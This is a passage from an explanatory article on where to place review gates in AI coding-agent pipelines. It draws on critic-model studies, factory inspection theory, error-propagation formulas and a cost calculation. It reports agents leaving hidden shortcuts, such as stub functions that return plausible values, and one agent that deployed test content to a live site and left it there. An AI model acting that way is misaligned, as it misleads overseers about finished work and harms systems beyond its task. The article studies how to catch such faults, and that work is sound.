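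The rule does not show that a final gate exposes early shortcuts. The final node ranks first because no later node corrects its faults, and a check there may still miss an error from stage 2. Vulnerability measures only how much harm a fault does once it exists, so a team would need to multiply it by the chance that the step goes wrong to estimate the expected harm. A later step may also catch a lost instruction or a garbled output more easily than a function that returns a plausible exchange rate. The agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, so the size of the effects may differ for current coding agents.

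### Independent review before acceptance

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, tested final checks that could lead to a repair, unlike the end check in the financial experiment. They compared 17 designs on seven coding models, including Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, using selected tasks from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. Without any added verification, the agents solved about 55% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 71% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

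Some designs prompted the agent at the start to verify its work, and others reminded it during the task. A third group stopped the agent when it tried to finish and prompted it to check again. In the remaining four designs, a separate and fairly cheap model, Qwen3.7-Plus, acted as a critic. The critic received the task and the agent's changes, and in two designs it also received the record of the agent's run. It could run its own tests but not edit the work. The agent then made repairs based on the critic's findings. The table gives the range of average gains in percentage points and the cost relative to running the agent without the added check.

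| Design | Gain, command-line tasks | Gain, software repair | Cost, command-line tasks | Cost, software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08× | 0.93–0.94× |
| Reminders during the task | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12× | 0.85–0.89× |
| Agent's finished work rejected | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76× | 1.48–1.56× |
| Separate critic before acceptance | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25× | 1.00–1.04× |

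The critic gave the best return for its cost. In one command-line task, an agent converted a program from COBOL, an old business language, to Python, and the agent's own checks passed. The critic then tried a transaction that pushed a balance below zero, and the Python version wrote a minus sign that the COBOL record format leaves out. The agent reproduced the fault and fixed it. The critic succeeded because it used an input that exposed the fault and gave the agent a failing example to work from.

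The gains varied widely between models. Kimi-K2.7-Code gained 14 to 21 points from the critic on software repair. Without that model, the average gains for the four critic designs fall to between 1.9 and 4.8 points. Each benchmark had only about 30 tasks, with three attempts per task, so small differences between designs may be due to chance.

On average, one final review by the critic turned about 13% to 23% of failures into successes, after subtracting any successes it turned into failures. The critic may have caught more problems than this, because some tasks were beyond the agent's ability and the agent did not always fix what the critic found. The figure is still low for a team that hopes to catch nearly everything at the end.

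More review helped, but with diminishing returns. On the command-line tasks, one critic in one round brought accuracy to 62.7%. A second round raised it to 65.6%, and four rounds reached only 66.1%. When the agent instead received the findings of four separate critics together, accuracy reached 65.8%, at 19% less cost than four rounds. Extra reviews may have added so little because they missed the same faults as earlier ones, or because the agent was unable to fix some faults.

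Two results support checking before the end, while the agent still has time to make repairs. When Zhang and colleagues triggered the rejection early enough to leave that time, the gains rose from 2.1 to 6.0 points on command-line tasks and from 4.1 to 6.2 on software repair. In another case, the critic correctly found that a program did not clean up after a cancelled task, but the run reached its 45-minute limit before the agent finished the repair.

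The agents rarely checked their work unprompted. In the baseline command-line runs, they ran a recognisable check after 6% to 14% of their editing steps, before making the next edit or ending the run. But telling an agent to check its work can do harm. When asked to recheck its work, one agent deployed test content to a live site, left it there and failed a task that it had otherwise passed.

The study does not settle whether independent review should come early or late. The agent checked its own work during the task, and a separate critic reviewed it only at the end, so the reviewer and the timing changed together. A direct test would use the same critic with the same budget, after an early stage in some runs and just before acceptance in others, on builds long enough for later stages to depend on earlier ones.

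### Factory inspection and all-or-nothing plans

Manufacturers have faced a similar choice for much longer. Inspecting a part after every step is expensive, but a defect found at the end may mean scrapping everything built around it. Several operations research papers treated where to place inspections as a mathematical problem.

The central result is easiest to see with a single stage. Suppose p is the chance that the stage leaves a shortcut, d is the share of shortcuts that an inspection catches, and c is the cost of the inspection. Repair costs r₀ if the inspection catches the shortcut, and F is the expected cost if the shortcut goes on to later stages. If a team inspects a fraction x of many similar pieces of work, the average cost per piece is

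cost = p·F + x·[c − p·d·(F − r₀)]

The first term is the cost without any inspection, and the bracket is the net cost of inspecting. Because the total cost is linear in x, the team should inspect everything if the bracket is negative and nothing if it's positive. If the bracket is zero, the amount of inspection doesn't change the cost.

Lindsay and Bishop (1964), in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, allowed both the location and the amount of inspection to vary across a production line. They showed that a plan at an extreme point, or corner, of the set of possible plans minimises the total cost of inspection and scrap. A planner therefore has to compare only a limited number of plans.

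White (1966), in *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans*, considered a process with several manufacturing stages and a final inspection. At each stage, the factory could inspect any number of items in a batch and replace the defective ones. Under certain conditions, the best plan is to inspect either the whole batch or none of it at each stage. Both papers find the best plan by dynamic programming, which breaks a sequence of decisions into smaller problems. The method can start at the last stage and work backwards, because the value of an early inspection depends on which defects later inspections will catch.

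Inspectors miss things, which complicates the result. Eppen and Hurst (1974) studied imperfect inspection in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*. They found that the conditions at each stage usually, but not always, divide into one range where inspection is worthwhile and one where it is not.

Passing an imperfect check makes a stage less likely to contain a shortcut but doesn't rule one out. If 20% of stages contain a shortcut and a check catches 75% of them without false alarms, then 5 of every 100 stages contain a missed shortcut and 80 are sound. A stage that passes therefore still has a 5 in 85 chance, or about 6%, of containing a shortcut. Repeating the same check is much less useful because fewer shortcuts remain to be found, and even less useful if it tends to miss the same ones.

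These models favor concentrated review over a light review of everything, but that result depends on certain conditions. The cost is no longer linear if reviewers become careless as their workload grows. If some pieces of work are riskier than others, a team should inspect those and skip the rest. Replacing a function may also require changes in all the code that uses it, whereas a factory can swap a bad part for a good one.

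### New errors and inherited errors

Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, adapted this kind of analysis to chains of agents. Their model separates errors that an agent inherits from errors that it makes itself. Each stage makes a new error with probability g. If its input is already wrong, a check catches the inherited error with probability ρ. If m is the share of wrong outputs at one stage, the share at the next is

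m(next) = g + (1 − g)·(1 − ρ)·m

The first term is the new errors. The second is the inherited errors that passed the check, counted only where the stage did not make a new error as well. In a long chain, the share settles at

m* = g / (g + ρ − g·ρ)

The table shows the expected share of wrong outputs when each stage has a 10% chance of making a new error.

| Number of stages | No checks | Each check catches 20% | Each check catches 60% |
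|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 29% | 16% |
| 25 | 93% | 36% | 16% |
| 100 | 100% | 36% | 16% |

Even a weak check at every stage stops errors from accumulating without limit. But a perfect check on inherited errors still leaves 10% of the final outputs wrong, because it misses the errors that the last stage adds. A team therefore needs a final check however good its intermediate checks are, which agrees with the *Sherlock* rule of checking the final node first.

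Anand and Singh also derive a rule for when a better check is worth its price:

extra cost of the better check ≤ λ·(1 − g)·μ·(extra catch rate)

Here, λ is the penalty for a wrong output and μ is the chance that the input is wrong. The factor 1 − g is included because catching an inherited error doesn't help if the next stage makes a new one. For example, if the penalty is 40 hours, 20% of inputs are wrong and g is 10%, raising the catch rate from 50% to 75% is worth up to 40 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 1.8 hours per stage.

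The "hidden tool degradation" in the title is a check that becomes unreliable without anyone knowing. For example, a test runner may be cheap and accurate until the environment it shares with the agent breaks, while an independent reviewer costs more but still works. In one simulated case, a policy that switched checks in response to warning signs reduced the error rate from 18.3% to 13.7% at the same cost. The policy had no advantage when the signs were uninformative.

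All these numbers come from simulations of the model, and the paper states that they are not evidence about deployed systems. In the model, work is either right or wrong, catches and new errors are independent, and no agent adapts its shortcuts to the check.

### Does late repair cost much more?

The usual argument for early review is that faults become much more expensive to fix the longer they remain. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every citation of this idea to a 1981 textbook and related work by the same author. One of the textbook's charts shows the cost of a fix rising about 100-fold before delivery in large projects.

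The researchers tested the claim with records from 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged their time in minutes and noted the phases in which each defect arose and was removed. The researchers estimated the repair time per defect by dividing the time spent on a review or test by the number of defects it removed, so the figures include time spent finding defects.

| Where the defect arose | Median repair at first review | At integration test | At system test |
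|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 minutes | 33 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Design | 11 minutes | 17 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Code | 10 minutes | 14 minutes | 13 minutes |

Most differences of this kind were not statistically significant. The only significant one was for planning errors, whose median repair time rose from 8 minutes in requirements review to 24 in unit testing. The slowest repairs followed a similar pattern. For requirements defects, the slowest 10% of repairs took more than 42 minutes at the first review and more than 126 at system test.

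Late repair may still take longer, even though the difference was not significant. Repair times varied widely, and the medians for requirements defects rose about twofold. But the data rule out a large increase as a general law of software development.

All the projects used a disciplined method with frequent inspections, most were small, and the median duration was about two months. Menzies and colleagues had no data from after delivery, and they note that the effect may persist in very large or architecturally complex systems. Nobody has measured the effect for agents' shortcuts. An agent may rewrite dependent code quickly, but a person still has to find the cause and review the new version. The study supports estimating the cost of late repair for each project, separately from the cost of a fault that escapes to users.

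### A break-even calculation

The invoicing project can show how these quantities combine, using invented numbers measured in hours of people's time. The team is deciding whether to review the exchange-rate function after stage 2. The final gate will happen either way.

Suppose the final gate catches a share f of the shortcuts that reach it. Repair at that point takes r = 5 hours. If the shortcut escapes, wrong invoices go to customers, and correcting them takes L = 40 hours. The expected cost of leaving a shortcut to the final gate is

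F = f·r + (1 − f)·L

An intermediate check reduces the expected cost of shortcuts only if a shortcut exists and the check catches it. The saving is then F minus the cost of early repair, r₀. The check pays when

p·d·(F − r₀) > c

Suppose the agent leaves a shortcut in stage 2 with probability p = 0.2, the check takes c = 2 hours and catches a fraction d = 0.75 of these shortcuts, and early repair takes r₀ = 1 hour.

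With a weak final gate (f = 0.3), F is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 40 = 29.5 hours. The check saves 0.2 × 0.75 × 28.5 = 4.3 hours on average and takes 2 hours, so it is worth doing. With a strong final gate (f = 0.8), F falls to 12 hours and the check saves only 1.65 hours, less than it takes. The time saved equals the time spent when f is about 0.73.

The catch rates f and d should count only shortcuts that somebody repairs. If a reviewer notices the stub and dismisses it, the outcome is the same as if the gate had missed it. Recorded runs often contain evidence that no agent acts on, and even a good test may miss a fault because the error disappears before it reaches the output. Both are reasons to expect a lower f than the quality of the final tests suggests. The cost c should also include the time reviewers spend on false alarms.

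Whether the check is worthwhile also depends on the other assumptions. With f = 0.3, it saves more time than it takes if the chance of a shortcut is above about 9%, but with f = 0.8 the chance has to be above 24%. If an escaped shortcut caused only 10 hours of extra work, the check would save 1.1 hours even with the weak final gate, which is less than the time the check takes. A team building an internal prototype could reasonably wait for the final gate, but that might not be reasonable for a team that sends invoices to customers.

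Adding a gate also changes the value of the others. Suppose the team with the weak final gate adds one after stage 4 that catches 75% of the remaining shortcuts, each of which takes 3 hours to repair at that point. The expected time lost to a shortcut passed on from stage 2 falls from 29.5 hours to 9.6. The gate after stage 2 then saves only 1.3 hours and is no longer worth running. A team that evaluates each gate separately would therefore add too many.

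### Reviewers that miss the same shortcuts

The calculation so far assumes that the final gate is equally likely to catch a shortcut whether or not the intermediate check would have caught it. That assumption fails if the same model or set of tests does both reviews. The result depends on how often the final gate would catch the shortcuts that the intermediate check finds.

If the intermediate check can catch 75 of 100 shortcuts and the final gate can catch 60 of the same 100, the value of the intermediate check depends on how many shortcuts both can catch.

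| Overlap between the gates | Of the 75, caught anyway at the end | Hours saved per check | Shortcuts that escape both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final gate catches only shortcuts that the early check also catches | 60 (80%) | 1.65 | 25 |
| Independent | 45 (60%) | 2.7 | 10 |
| Final gate catches everything that the early check misses | 35 (47%) | 3.4 | 0 |

With complete overlap, the early check saves less than the 2 hours it takes, although it would save more than that if the gates were independent. The break-even point falls from f = 0.73 to 0.55. With the least possible overlap, the check saves well over 2 hours. Each gate's catch rate is the same in every row, so a team can't choose between these arrangements on catch rates alone.

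The three identical gates in *The Hallucination Snowball* are close to the first row, since the second and third caught almost nothing that the first had missed. A team could reduce this overlap by using different methods. For example, a person could read the exchange-rate function after stage 2, and the final gate could compare complete invoices with amounts calculated by hand.

### Early work that is expensive to change

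The repair time r also differs between stages. A wrong label in the monthly report affects nothing else, so it takes about as long to fix at the end as at the beginning. If the database from stage 1 has no field for an invoice's currency, a late repair may involve changing the database, the code that computes totals, the reports and the invoices already stored. The *SpecBench* experiments had a similar problem with an SQL database whose parts were built separately.

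The table gives the expected saving from a two-hour check for different late repair times. The other numbers are unchanged, and the gates are again independent.

| Late repair time (r) | Saving with a weak final gate (f = 0.3) | Saving with a strong final gate (f = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4.1 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 5 hours | 4.3 hours | 1.65 hours |
| 20 hours | 5.0 hours | 3.5 hours |

With a weak final gate, the check is worth running at every stage and repair time makes little difference, because most of the expected cost comes from shortcuts that escape. With a strong final gate, the check is worth running only where late repair is slow. If late repair takes more than about 14 hours, the check is worth running even when the final gate catches every shortcut, because most of the expected cost then comes from rebuilding.
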